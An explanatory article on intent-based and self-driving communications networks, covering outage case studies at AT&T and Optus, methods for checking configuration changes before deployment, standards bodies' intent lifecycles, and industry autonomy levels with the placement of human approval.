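# Intent-based and self-driving networks with verified limits on automation

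## How networks are changed, and what it means to check a change first

In an intent-based or self-driving communications network, software takes a statement of the desired outcome, works out the equipment settings needed to achieve it, applies them, and corrects them as conditions change, with little help from people. Engineers call this statement an intent, and it specifies what the network should achieve but not how. Operators, the telecom companies and cloud providers that run networks, are building such systems in stages. They add guardrails, which are mechanisms that can block, limit or undo an automated change.

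### The equipment and its settings

A network carries data in packets, small blocks that each carry a destination address. A router receives packets on one link and sends them out on another. *The Disruptions of 5G on Data-driven Technologies and Applications* (2019) divides this work into two planes. The data plane is the local step in which a router picks the output link for each arriving packet. The control plane determines the path packets take from router to router between source and destination. Routers traditionally work out these paths by exchanging messages with their neighbours, though in many newer networks a central server does it. A base station is the radio equipment that connects the phones in one area to the rest of the network. An operator's base stations together make up its radio access network, or RAN.

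Each device has a configuration, a set of instructions that covers its addresses, the neighbours it exchanges routes with, the packets it should discard and, for a base station, the power and angle of its antennas, among other things. Engineers usually work through a management system instead of logging in to thousands of devices one by one. This software runs on separate servers, collects counters and alarms from the devices, builds a view of the whole network and sends out new configurations.

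Raghunathan, Beckett and colleagues (2022) note in *ACORN* that misconfigurations are frequent and lead to outages and security breaches. The damage can be wide because devices act on what they receive from one another, and because the equipment at the centre of a mobile network serves millions of phones at once. On 22 February 2024 an employee of the US carrier AT&T Mobility put a misconfigured piece of equipment into service. About three minutes later the network automatically entered a "protect mode", a guardrail that shut down all connections to keep the bad traffic from spreading. This cut the voice and 5G data systems off from the radio towers and affected more than 125 million registered devices, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC study pins all blame on AT&T for massive mobile outage*. Reversing the change took close to two hours, but restoring full service took at least twelve,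 because so many phones tried to register again that they overwhelmed the registration systems, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet*.

### The ordinary change process

Operators have long had a procedure meant to prevent this. Details vary, but *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the equipment maker Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, describes the common steps. Engineers record the purpose of the change in a ticketing system, write an impact assessment of the equipment and services it could affect, and then draw up a test plan. A change advisory board of colleagues reviews all three documents. If the board approves, engineers prepare the candidate change (a proposed change not yet applied to the network), test it against the plan and revise it. The board then meets again to review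 the results before allowing the change into the live network. Engineers usually apply it in a change window, an agreed period, often at night, when few customers are using the service. Afterwards they watch the alarms and traffic counters.

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), a notice from the US communications regulator, lists practices that would support these steps: trying upgrades in a laboratory that imitates the target network and its load, verifying complex configuration changes before committing them, testing again afterwards, and having a written plan for backing out. Most of this advice was old, and the regulator judged that following it would probably have prevented or reduced the AT&T outage. AT&T's own rules already required a peer review, but the faulty equipment never had one.

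The outage at the Australian operator Optus on 18 September 2025 is a harder case because the reviews did take place. Nokia engineers were upgrading eighteen firewalls, devices that filter traffic, for Optus. The first fifteen upgrades went well. Before starting the sixteenth, an engineer isolated the firewall without first diverting its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls. For almost 14 hours, about three quarters of emergency calls from the affected states and territories failed, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a commentary on the independent review that Kerry Schott led for the Optus board.

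Schott's review lists ten mistakes, which touch nearly every step of the process. Some engineers missed the meetings on impact. Others chose a procedure from 2022 that lacked the diversion step, and three reviewers overlooked the gap. The paperwork classed the change as having no impact. Alerts went off during the upgrade, but Nokia's engineers took them for a side effect of the work. Optus had also given its contractor incorrect instructions, according to RNZ (2025). Monitoring did not make up for these mistakes. Optus's chief executive said the company's measurements had shown nothing abnormal after the change, and that it did not specifically monitor the carriage of emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. The review found that Optus did count these calls, but only as a national total, in which a regional failure did not stand out.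 The Australian Communications and Media Authority has since gone to the Federal Court, alleging that Optus breached two obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026).

Schott attributed the outage to a lack of care and of discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer carried out the chosen, peer-reviewed procedure exactly, and had isolated the firewall as a precaution. An older precaution also contributed. Optus had cut a timer for emergency-call attempts from 600 seconds to 10 to help one model of phone, and this was the only significant difference the review found between how Optus and other Australian networks handled emergency calls. The commentary overstates slightly when it says that none of the ten mistakes was a failure to follow process, since skipping an impact meeting surely counts. But its main point seems right. Three people read a document without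 noticing that a line was missing, and telling the next three to read more carefully is a weak remedy. A program with a good enough description of the network could instead work out where an emergency call would go with that firewall offline.

### From autonomic computing to self-driving networks

In the early 2000s, researchers at IBM argued that computer systems were becoming too complex for even skilled people to install, tune and repair. They proposed that systems should manage themselves, and called this autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a unit made up of a resource, such as a server or a database, and a program that manages it. The manager runs a loop in which it monitors the resource, analyses the measurements, plans a response and executes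 it, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. In network terms this is a closed loop, meaning software that measures, decides, acts and measures again without waiting for a person.

Kephart and Chess expected administrators to hand over control to software gradually. Software would first collect information for them, then suggest actions, and only later act on lower-level decisions, as the technology improved and people came to trust it. They also expected software to check its own changes. In their example, an accounting system installs an upgrade, tests it, finds faulty output and returns to the old version within minutes. But they thought no test system could capture the size and complexity of a real one, so a new component might have to be tested in service, alongside older components that people already trusted.

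Software-defined networking (SDN) then made networks easier to control from software. It moves the control plane out of the individual routers and switches and into a central program, which has a view of the whole network and can install forwarding rules anywhere in it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes the shift to intent-based networking, in which engineers declare an outcome instead of configuring devices, and the management system finds a way to achieve it and keeps checking that it holds.

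The phrase "self-driving network" comes from the equipment maker Juniper, whose chief technology officer for engineering, Kireeti Kompella, presented it in March 2016 by analogy with cars. *The Self-Driving Network* (Kompella, 2017) set out five stages: manual operation, visualisation, analysis and prediction, recommendation, and autonomous decisions. As a challenge, Kompella proposed running a data centre for six months with no human intervention, "not even from afar". Kompella told Computerworld, in *Juniper envisages self-driving networks*, that most of the components already existed except decision-making, which would use machine learning. According to the slides, hand-written rules are slow to produce but easy to predict, whereas machine learning picks up complex behaviour quickly but can reach strange conclusions and makes it hard to tell what the system has learned.

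Feamster and Rexford (2017) make the fullest academic case from that period in *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves*. They argue that twenty years earlier, researchers could use equations to predict how a single protocol would behave. Real networks now combine too many interacting parts for that, so control should rest on models learned from data about the whole system. SDN does not remove the difficulty, because its control programs still gather their own data and install low-level rules. Measurement and control also remain separate, and people carry information between them, which adds delay and room for error. Feamster and Rexford would take people out of this loop wherever possible.

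In one of its examples of what would replace them, an engineer might ask the network to minimise congestion, stated as the sum over all links of f(u/c). Here u is the traffic on a link, c is the link's capacity, and f is a convex function, so the penalty rises faster as the link fills up. The traffic u is the sum of v times r over all pairs of entry and exit points, where v is the volume of traffic going from one point to the other and r is the fraction of that volume that the routing sends over the link. From this goal, the software can derive that it must measure the volumes v and set the fractions r, and then solve for the best routes.

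Feamster and Rexford also note that network faults are rare and often unique, typically arising when a misconfigured device interacts with others in a way nobody has seen before. This is a problem for their own programme, because a model trained on past failures may miss the next one. They use it to argue for collecting better data, but it is at least as good a reason not to rely on a learned controller alone to check its own changes, a topic the paper has no section on.

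### Proposing, checking and committing

The usual way to limit such a controller is to separate the right to propose a change from the right to commit it, or make it live. Many routers already do this for human users by keeping a draft configuration separate from the running one until someone issues a commit command. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to software built around language models, which may draft a configuration change but not apply it. The paper describes each degree of autonomy by the tools a system may read with, the tools it may write with, and the gates it cannot bypass to reach the live network. The gates can include policy checks, human approval, a trial on a small part of the network and rules for reversing the change. The proposer can then be inventive or opaque, because safety depends on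 the gates and the kind of check they perform.

In an example network of four routers, customer A connects to router R1 and service B to router R4. Two paths run between them, one through R2 and one through R3. R1 currently sends A's traffic through R2 and falls back on R3 if that path breaks. A candidate change would replace R1's routes to B with a single route through R3 and install a filter on R3 that discards all traffic except the kinds on a permitted list. The list leaves out emergency calls. The operator wants A to always be able to reach B. This requirement is an invariant, a property that must hold in every state of the network, whichever application asks for a change.

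A formal check is a calculation showing that a property holds in every case a model covers. It first needs an exact definition of "always". Here, "always" could reasonably mean that every kind of packet from A arrives at B when all links are working, and still arrives if any one link fails. With four links, that makes five situations. A packet's port number, which often indicates the application it belongs to, can take 65,536 values, but the program can group packets that the routers treat alike instead of trying each value. For the candidate change, it would return two counterexamples, an emergency call that R3 discards and a broken link next to R3 that leaves A with no route.

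*Plankton* (2019) distinguishes formal tools that inspect the data plane, and so cannot verify a configuration before deployment, from those that work out the consequences of the configuration itself. The second task is harder, but it is now feasible for large networks. Raghunathan and colleagues checked reachability on networks of about 37,000 routers, though these had regular data-centre layouts and machine-generated routing policies, which are tidier than what most operators have.

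Engineers can test a change on a software imitation of the network, using a simulator or an emulator. A simulator calculates how traffic would behave, while an emulator runs the routers' actual software on virtual machines. According to Data Center Knowledge, Microsoft built a system that simulates its entire global network to try out changes before deployment. If an engineer loads the candidate change into four virtual routers and sends an ordinary test packet from A to B, the packet arrives as long as the filter's list includes test packets, so the test passes even though emergency calls still fail. Emulators can also miss timing faults. Routers may settle into different routes depending on which message arrives first, and *Plankton* points out that emulating the devices and then checking the result does not cover these possibilities. The paper adds that capturing both the timing and the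 quirks of each manufacturer's software in one tool appears to be a difficult open problem.

Checking a change more realistically also takes more computing power. Auge and colleagues rank four methods from least to most realistic: mathematical models, simulation, emulation and physical copies. The size of network each method can handle falls in the same order. The mathematical models they discuss cover routes and filters but not traffic.

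A monitor on the live network measures what happens after the commit. It doesn't need a model or imitation of the network, so it can detect faults nobody thought of, provided they disturb something it measures. By then customers have felt the fault, and the monitor can only shorten the harm by raising an alarm or triggering a reversal.

The table adds two more faults to the four-router case: a path through R3 with too little capacity for the evening's traffic, and a bug that crashes R3 when it loads the filter.

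| Fault | Formal check over a model | Test in a simulator or emulator | Monitor on the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter on R3 discards emergency calls | Caught, if the model includes filters | Caught only if the test places an emergency call | Visible once calls fail, if emergency calls have their own regional count |
| A has no fallback route | Caught, if the property covers link failures | Caught only if the test breaks a link next to R3 | Invisible until such a link breaks, perhaps months later |
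| The path through R3 is too narrow | Missed, because the model has no traffic volumes | Caught by a simulator with realistic traffic | Visible at the evening peak, hours after a night-time change |
| R3's software crashes on loading the filter | Missed, because the model assumes working software | Caught by an emulator running the same software version | Visible at once, with service already down |

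The formal check would correctly find that the narrow path connects A to B, but the property being checked doesn't specify how much traffic must reach B. Simulators have a different limitation. Belter and Głąbowski observe that network digital twins, software copies that operators keep up to date with the real network, can predict what an action is likely to do but don't determine whether to allow it. Somebody still has to write down which predicted results are acceptable.

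### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems in general. It defines a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and how uncertain that description is. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This evidence may be a proof covering all inputs, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as computation increases. The world model must also cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The guarantee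 can apply to the AI system's outputs, so it does not depend on how developers built the system or whether anyone can interpret its workings. In the four-router example, the model of routes and filters would serve as the world model, "A can always reach B" as the safety specification, and the program that found the two counterexamples as the verifier.

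## The intent lifecycle in the IRTF and ETSI documents

Standards bodies and research groups have spent several years describing how an engineer's intent should reach the devices that carry it out, and how the result should be reported back. The most general description is *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315; Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022). It comes from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a research body that works alongside the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. RFC 9315 is an informational document, not a standard. It records the consensus of a single research group and carries a notice that its results might not be suitable for deployment.

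### Intents, policies and service models

Clemm and colleagues distinguish intents from policies and service models, two older ways of managing a network without configuring each device. A policy is a rule with a trigger, conditions and an action, such as sending an alert when the load on a link passes a threshold. A service model is a structured description of something a customer receives, such as a private connection between two offices.

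A hospital that exchanges patient records with a data centre may need short delays. In a policy, an engineer might write that the router should switch to another path if delay on the current one exceeds 12 milliseconds. The engineer has to foresee the circumstances and choose the response. A service model would record that the hospital has a connection of a certain class, but separate software would have to set up the connection and keep it fast. An intent would be "keep delay for hospital traffic under 15 milliseconds". The management system would have to find a way to do this and keep doing it until someone withdraws the request.

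Some of the examples in RFC 9315 are deliberately loose. One is an instruction to collect extra data whenever delay fluctuates significantly, and it counts as an intent partly because it doesn't define "significantly". The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is stricter, holding in a September 2024 study of intent-driven networks that sender and receiver must agree unambiguously on an intent's meaning. A checker needs the stricter version because it can't compare a measurement with "significantly". The two positions are compatible if the software removes the vagueness before it acts.

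This roughly matches the second of the RFC's six principles, "one touch but not one shot". The engineer states the goal once and the system takes over, but it may take several rounds of questions to reach a usable statement. The first principle is to keep all validated intents in one authoritative store, so that software can compare what the network should be doing with what it is doing. Under the other four, the system makes its own decisions but reports and escalates to people, it learns from results, the network discloses its capabilities, and users think only about outcomes. Learning makes checking harder, because the same intent may produce a different configuration next year.

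### One intent from request to report

Clemm and colleagues divide the lifecycle into fulfilment, which puts an intent into effect, and assurance, which checks whether the network complies with it. Fulfilment begins with recognising the intent. "Hospital traffic" could mean one site or six, and "under 15 milliseconds" could apply to the average or to nearly every packet, so the software should ask the engineer which is meant. Newer systems often use a language model for this. Suppose the engineer decides that the limit applies to 99% of packets between the hospital's main site, at router R1 in the four-router network from the previous section, and its records service, at R4.

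The software then translates the intent into a plan. It calculates that the path through R3 is faster than the current one through R2 and works out the routes and filters that each router needs. The last fulfilment function, orchestration, sends these settings to the routers in a workable order.

Assurance starts with monitoring, here by measuring the delay. Compliance assessment compares the measurements with the stored intent and checks whether the latest change had the desired effect. If the delay has risen to 17 milliseconds, the software takes a compliance action, such as moving other traffic off the path or, if it can't solve the problem, alerting the engineers. Reporting turns the routers' counters into measures the engineer can relate to the original request, such as the share of the hospital's packets that arrived in time.

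Two loops join these functions. The inner loop runs from monitoring through assessment back to planning and configuration, with no person in it. The outer loop includes the engineer, who reads the reports and may change the intent, for example from 15 to 20 milliseconds if 15 is too expensive. The engineer is therefore "on the loop", which means they can watch and intervene but don't approve individual changes.

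### ETSI's management domains

ETSI formed its group on zero-touch network and service management (ZSM) in December 2017 (Sprecher, 2021, *The recently released ETSI ZSM specification on closed-loop enablers*). ETSI's *Reference Architecture* (2019) lists closed-loop automation among its design principles. The architecture splits an operator's network into management domains, typically the radio network, the transport network that carries traffic between sites, and the core that connects calls and data sessions. An end-to-end domain above them manages services that cross all three.

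Closed loops are managed objects in this architecture. ETSI's *Closed-Loop Automation* (2021) covers their governance and lifecycle, so management software can give a loop a goal, read its status and retire it. ETSI's *Intent-driven Closed Loops* (2024) connects these loops to intents, so software can run a ready-made loop for an intent or assemble a new one.

Each intent has one owner and one handler, both usually programs. The owner creates the intent and is normally the only party that may change or delete it. The handler accepts or rejects the intent and tries to fulfil it. In the hospital case, the end-to-end domain would handle the original intent. It would split the limit, say into 6 milliseconds for radio, 5 for transport and 4 for the core, and become the owner of three smaller intents.

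The split can fail even when the numbers add up to 15. If each domain keeps 99% of packets within its share, the 1% that miss may be different packets in each domain. Up to 3% could then miss the overall limit while all three domains report success. The end-to-end domain has to combine their reports and split the intent again if necessary, but it would detect this fault only if it also measured end-to-end delay.

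An owner normally sees only results. If a handler finds several imperfect solutions, it can use an optional operation called Judge to ask the owner to rank the solutions' expected outcomes. The handler doesn't disclose the actions behind those outcomes, because ETSI assumes that the owner couldn't understand the actions. If the owner can't answer, the handler chooses. Many human approval processes instead take no action by default until someone approves.

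### The TM Forum and 3GPP models

TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, and 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, also have their own intent models. Their definitions of intent are close to ETSI's, which borrows TM Forum's wording, but the models differ in scope and structure. TM Forum has a general vocabulary for any network or business goal, which specialist bodies can extend with their own terms. 3GPP has a template for mobile networks, in which an intent consists of expectations about an object, such as a group of cells, with targets and contexts. A target is something for the system to achieve, while a context is a condition under which the target applies and which the system should not try to bring about.

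ETSI's 2024 study gives the example of a request to keep radio link failures below 2% when load is above 50%. If the request doesn't mark the load as context, a handler could treat it as a second target and try to keep the network busy. Intents may also have to be converted from one model to another, for instance when an end-to-end domain that uses TM Forum's model sends an intent to a radio domain that uses 3GPP's. ETSI notes that this conversion needs further work. It could also change a requirement that applies to 99% of packets into one that applies only to the average.

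3GPP's *Intent driven management*, a clause of the specification TS 28.312, lists what the receiving system must be able to do: validate the intent, translate it into actions and evaluate the result. A neighbouring clause, *Intent driven closed-loop*, states that the way a loop satisfies an intent "shall not be standardized", which leaves the choice to whoever builds the system. Both texts are from Release 17 of the specification, but by May 2026 ETSI was citing Release 19. In a November 2025 IRTF draft, Fioccola (2025) follows several use cases through the lifecycle.

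### Where the checks fall

The table takes the hospital's intent through the lifecycle again, with one plausible error at each step.

| Step | Possible error | Who or what could catch it | Place of the check in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The software leaves out the hospital's second site | The engineer, if the software shows its interpretation | Clemm and colleagues recommend a dialogue before fulfilment |
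| Accepting | No available path is fast enough | The handler, through a feasibility check | Optional for ETSI; 3GPP lists validation of the intent |
| Splitting | The domains' shares add up to 16 milliseconds | The end-to-end domain, by adding them up | ETSI describes a new split after the domains report |
| Translating | A new filter on R3 discards emergency calls | A formal check, or a trial that places such a call | ETSI describes trials on a digital twin but doesn't require them |
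| Orchestrating | R3 rejects its new settings | The management system | During or after the change |
| Monitoring | The probes miss the busiest hour | An engineer who reviews the measurements, or the hospital | Left to the operator |
| Correcting | The loop slows another customer's traffic to help the hospital | The handler, if the other customer has an intent | ETSI requires handlers to be able to report the degradation |
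| Reporting | The hospital has moved its records service, so the intent is out of date | The engineer | The outer loop, after the fact |

The checks before deployment mostly concern the intent, not the candidate change that software derives from it. The RFC's lifecycle diagram puts validation on the assurance side, where its input is observations of the live network. The diagram shows no step between planning a configuration and applying it. Safeguards appear only in the security section, where Clemm and colleagues suggest verifying intents, detecting harmful behaviour automatically and rolling back to a safe earlier state.

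ETSI's specification has more formal weight but isn't much stricter on this point. It requires every system that manages intents to support creating, reading, updating and deleting them, but makes the feasibility check optional. None of its fifteen general requirements calls for a check of each candidate change. The most promising passage, on conflicts between intents, describes trying possible solutions on a network digital twin and applying one to the physical network only after finding a satisfactory result. This is a good method, but an operator could comply with the specification without using it.

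The 2024 study also proposes testing the handler itself, because an operator that adopts intents gives up control to software whose behaviour it doesn't know in advance. Testers would give the handler sample intents in a sandbox, on a digital twin or on part of the live network, and observe what it does. These tests are useful, but they cover only a selection of cases and don't check the next change the handler will propose.

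These gaps are defensible because the documents mainly describe interfaces between systems from different manufacturers, and a standard that prescribed one kind of verifier might soon be out of date. An operator can add its own verifier, but the design hides the handler's actions from the owner, so a separate verifier would need access to the handler's plans. ETSI allows handlers to disclose their planned actions to authorised users but does not require it. Without this disclosure, the same component plans the change, applies it and reports on its success.

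An intent can also leave out something important. According to ETSI's study, engineers using a purely intent-driven system must state every goal as an intent, including those that people would consider common sense. The hospital's intent does not cover emergency calls. If the filter on R3 discards them, the remaining packets may well arrive in under 15 milliseconds, and the handler would report the intent as fulfilled because discarded packets have no delay to measure.

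### Drift and contradiction

Clemm and colleagues call it intent drift when a network meets an intent at first but gradually meets it less well or stops meeting it. One cause is a lower-level change made for another reason, such as the shorter emergency-call timer at Optus, which engineers introduced to help one model of phone. Under the RFC, systems should detect drift when it happens or is about to happen, judge its severity, and either correct it or alert people. This works well for delay, which software can measure continuously, but poorly for a property like having a fallback route, where the measurements look normal until a link breaks. A formal check repeated after every change would find that kind of drift, but the lifecycle doesn't include one.

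Intents arrive while the network is running, so engineers can't resolve all contradictions in advance. ETSI's study sorts these conflicts into syntax-level, action-level and impact-level. Software can detect a syntax-level conflict by reading the intents, for example when one requires throughput below 5 megabits per second in a cell and another requires more than 8. An action-level conflict occurs when, for example, one intent requires a power-saving function to be on and another requires it to be off. In an impact-level conflict, both actions are possible but one undoes the benefit of the other, as when power saving weakens the coverage that a new antenna angle was meant to improve. The specification requires support for detecting conflicts, but its worked procedure begins when monitoring finds that an intent is not being met, and a customer may already have noticed by then.

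ETSI lists several ways to settle a conflict between intents. The study suggests averaging the requirements as an even-handed compromise, but in its own throughput example the average of 6.5 megabits per second satisfies neither intent. The specification proposes utility functions, which score how well the network meets each intent. The handler picks the option with the highest total, which could be a simple sum. Suppose one option increases the hospital's delay, lowering its score from 1 to 0.2, and raises the scores of ten office customers from 0.8 to 0.9 each. The offices gain 1.0 in total and the hospital loses 0.8, so a handler that sums the scores would choose that option. The operator can prevent this by ranking the hospital above the offices, if someone anticipates the problem. The hospital can't set that ranking itself, because an owner may set priorities only among its own intents.

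In the RFC's security section, Clemm and colleagues suggest placing intents about the network's security at a "deeper" level, where they override other intents and ordinary operations can't modify them. This is closer to an invariant, and an operator could protect emergency calls in the same way.

ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026) accepts that conflicts among several intents are still an unsolved problem, and that even one objective can be hard to specify. It gives the example of a cleaning robot, whose objective could list the movements to make, the kinds of dirt to remove or how the floor should look afterwards. The study proposes a second loop that redesigns the first when it meets an unfamiliar problem, such as a customer whose video stutters while every key performance indicator (KPI), a measurement operators use to judge a network, looks normal. ETSI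 acknowledges that such autonomy is less predictable than ordinary automation. A handler might be running different logic within months of passing its tests. A January 2026 ETSI report on software agents distinguishes fully autonomous agents from supervised ones, which need approval from a person or another agent before taking critical actions.

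## The six autonomy levels and where human approval sits

The ETSI and IRTF documents describe how an intent-driven loop works, but an operator still has to decide how much of it to hand over to software. TM Forum started its autonomous networks project in 2019, and its *Autonomous Networks whitepaper* (2019) aimed to give the industry a shared way to classify network automation. Its autonomy levels run from 0 to 5, like those for self-driving cars, and divide five kinds of task between people and the system.

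Awareness means collecting and cleaning data, such as alarms and traffic counters. Analysis means working out what is wrong, or soon will be, and recommending remedies. Decision means evaluating the remedies and choosing one, and execution means applying it. Handling intent means turning a goal into detailed rules for the other four tasks and reporting whether the network meets the goal. The table follows TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024).

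| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent | Applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | People | People | People | People | People | – |
| 1: assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People | Select scenarios |
| 2: partial autonomy | System | Both | Both | People | People | Select scenarios |
| 3: conditional autonomy | System | System | Both | Both | People | Select scenarios |
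| 4: high autonomy | System | System | System | System | Both | Select scenarios |
| 5: full autonomy | System | System | System | System | System | All scenarios |

### From approving to watching

The decision column shows where human approval is needed. At Level 2, software can help narrow down a fault, but an engineer makes every decision. At Level 3, people and software share the decisions, and at Level 4 the software makes them. TM Forum describes this last step as a change from systems assisting people to people assisting machines.

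Engineers often describe this change as a move from having a human "in the loop" to having one "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens. The engineer in the RFC's lifecycle is on the loop, watching and able to intervene. Levels 0 to 2 keep a human in the loop, and Level 4 normally puts them on it. Level 3 can be either, because "both" doesn't specify how people and software share the work. One operator's software might propose every change and wait for approval, while another's might restart frozen equipment by itself and ask only about rarer faults. Approval of each routine action therefore ends by Level 4, and may end earlier for some actions.

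People write the rules for a Level 3 loop, whereas at Level 4, according to TM Forum, AI generates rules so that the network can optimise itself. A Level 4 network might therefore act without an engineer's approval, using a rule the engineer did not know in advance.

At Level 4, people still set the goals and the policies for translating them, replace broken hardware, and take over when the software can't solve a problem. In TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management, they also review certain repairs and high-risk commands before the system carries them out. The target is automatic handling of at least 90% of the sub-scenarios, which leaves up to 10% for people. This human involvement is a little at odds with the table, which gives all decisions at Level 4 to the system.

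A lot then depends on which commands the operator classes as high-risk. The paperwork for the Optus firewall upgrade listed it as having no impact, so a rule requiring human approval only for high-risk commands would probably have let it through without review.

### The 3GPP and ITU schemes

3GPP's *Levels of autonomous network* (TS 28.100, 2022) divides the five kinds of task between people and the system exactly as TM Forum does, although some of the levels have different names. It covers only mobile networks but in more detail, breaking jobs such as fault management into individual tasks. A note to its table says that at every level, a decision that a person has reviewed takes priority over the system's own. An engineer can therefore overrule a Level 4 system, but this helps only if the engineer reviews the decision before the system acts or can still undo the action.

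In Release 17, the specification also lists what management systems must let their users do at Levels 1 to 3, such as setting the rules for choosing a repair, but it leaves the additional requirements for Level 4 unspecified. 3GPP has also studied how to evaluate the levels, and ETSI's *Study on evaluation of autonomous network levels* (2025) is the Release 19 edition of that work.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, calls its scheme "intelligence levels". Its Recommendation Y.3173, a framework for evaluating these levels in future networks, dates from February 2020. According to the ITU, one of its study groups told 3GPP, TM Forum and ETSI in June 2021 that it was starting further work on levels for network operation and management with AI, and it corresponded with 3GPP about levels until January 2022.

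### One repair at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose the control software in a base station freezes at two in the morning and three of its nine cells go off the air. The management system receives sixty alarms, many of them from neighbouring equipment that has lost contact with the failed cells. The recovery actions listed by 3GPP include restarting the software, switching to backup hardware and reverting to an earlier software version. A restart would take a few minutes and affect only the three failed cells. Reverting would take all nine cells off the air for twenty minutes, but would fix the problem if the new version caused it.

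At Level 2, the system collects the data and filters out redundant alarms using rules that engineers have set. It recognises that the cells have failed and traces the failure to the control unit. An engineer then reads the logs, finds that the latest software version gradually uses up the unit's memory, and decides to restore the earlier version. The system carries out the instruction.

At Level 3, the system can also find the root cause, again using rules from engineers. For certain faults, it can work out and choose a remedy too. If the operator has written rules for choosing a remedy for memory faults, the system can reinstall the earlier version on its own, or the operator can require it to ask first. For a fault without such rules, an engineer takes over once the system has found the cause.

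At Level 4, the engineers supply a goal, such as restoring service within thirty minutes, and the system derives its own rules for filtering, diagnosis and repair. It might detect the memory filling up hours before the cells would fail and restart the unit in time. Afterwards it reports whether it met the goal. An engineer would see the repair beforehand only if the operator had classed it as high-risk.

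If a unit has burnt out and there is no backup, somebody has to drive to the site to repair it. 3GPP leaves such repairs out of the classification, so they don't lower the network's autonomy level.

### A level belongs to a job

The table's last column refers to "select scenarios". For TM Forum, a scenario combines one kind of operation with one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. An operator could therefore repair base stations at Level 4 while handling customer complaints at Level 2. 3GPP says a whole network's level reflects all its jobs, and that autonomy is harder to achieve across several domains than within one.

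An Australian case shows how narrow a scenario can be. In June 2026, the wholesale broadband operator NBN Co and its supplier Ericsson earned the country's first Level 4 validation, according to Telecoms Tech News (2026). The validation covers atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and generates and applies a fix, with automatic rollback. Ericsson said this works without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Evaluating that claim requires knowing how often non-standard events occur and who handles them.

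Fault management in the RAN, the job in the worked example, has also reached Level 4. The Malaysian operator DNB and Ericsson obtained a Level 4 validation for it in November 2026, according to TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026). Most operators, though, remain between Levels 2 and 3 across their operations as a whole.

TM Forum accepts that Level 4 can't cover everything. A system may be unable to choose an action when several closed loops have conflicting objectives, a problem ETSI also regards as unsolved. Some operators may never adopt Level 5 in their live networks because they don't want to exclude people completely.

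### How operators obtain a level

TM Forum developed its Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET) in 2024, in workshops with operators such as Orange and Telefónica and suppliers such as Ericsson and Huawei. ANLET is a set of questionnaires, one for each scenario. Each question covers one task and has a weight, and the weighted answers produce a score.

One question in the RAN fault management questionnaire, weighted at 5%, is whether the system collects data automatically in various fault scenarios. The best answer is that it does, and the next best is that it does so using rules or templates that people define. Below that, people select the data items each time, and in the lowest answer they use the system to collect the data themselves.

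About two dozen operators tried the tool in 2024. In the second round, fault management scored an average of 2.8 in the RAN and 2.5 in the core. Fractional scores make the levels harder to interpret because the score alone doesn't show whether an engineer still approves the repair. One system can score 2.8 by collecting data well and leaving decisions to people, while another can get the same score by making more of its own decisions from poorer data.

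Operators first used ANLET to grade themselves, and the scores in Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* also come from self-assessments. In June 2025 TM Forum added a validation service, which its *DTW Ignite* (2025) describes as an independent audit of the results. Only evaluators who have completed its training may carry out and submit an assessment. According to TM Forum (2025), the Danish operator TDC NET, working with Ericsson, received the first Level 4 validation, for saving energy in the RAN.

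In November 2025, TM Forum presented 37 certifications, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. TM Forum's announcement at the time gave a figure of 35, for 21 operator networks. The programme also certifies Levels 2 and 3 (TM Forum, 2025), so neither figure is a count of Level 4 systems. A year later, TM Forum awarded more than 35 validations at the same annual event, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026).

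In its March 2026 progress report, TM Forum itself called the ANLET tool too subjective and too high-level, and it is working on improvements, according to Fierce Network. Subjectivity could arise, for instance, in the question about data collection, which covers disconnected equipment, failed cells and faults on the links to the antennas. An operator whose system needs a hand-written template for only one of these could reasonably choose either of the top two answers. In an earlier survey of 111 people at 82 companies, 24% called credible evaluation of levels a serious challenge and another 58% found it somewhat challenging, according to *Autonomous networks* (Webb and Bushaus, 2024).

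Better evidence would come from live networks. TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics* reports that participants in a TM Forum discussion wanted Level 4 results backed by measured repair times, energy use and service availability. TM Forum has since arranged for CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, to supply certified experts and support validation in live networks, according to Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation*.

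### What the scale leaves out

Even a perfectly objective ANLET score would measure only who does the work, because the table has no column for how well anyone checks an action before it reaches the network.

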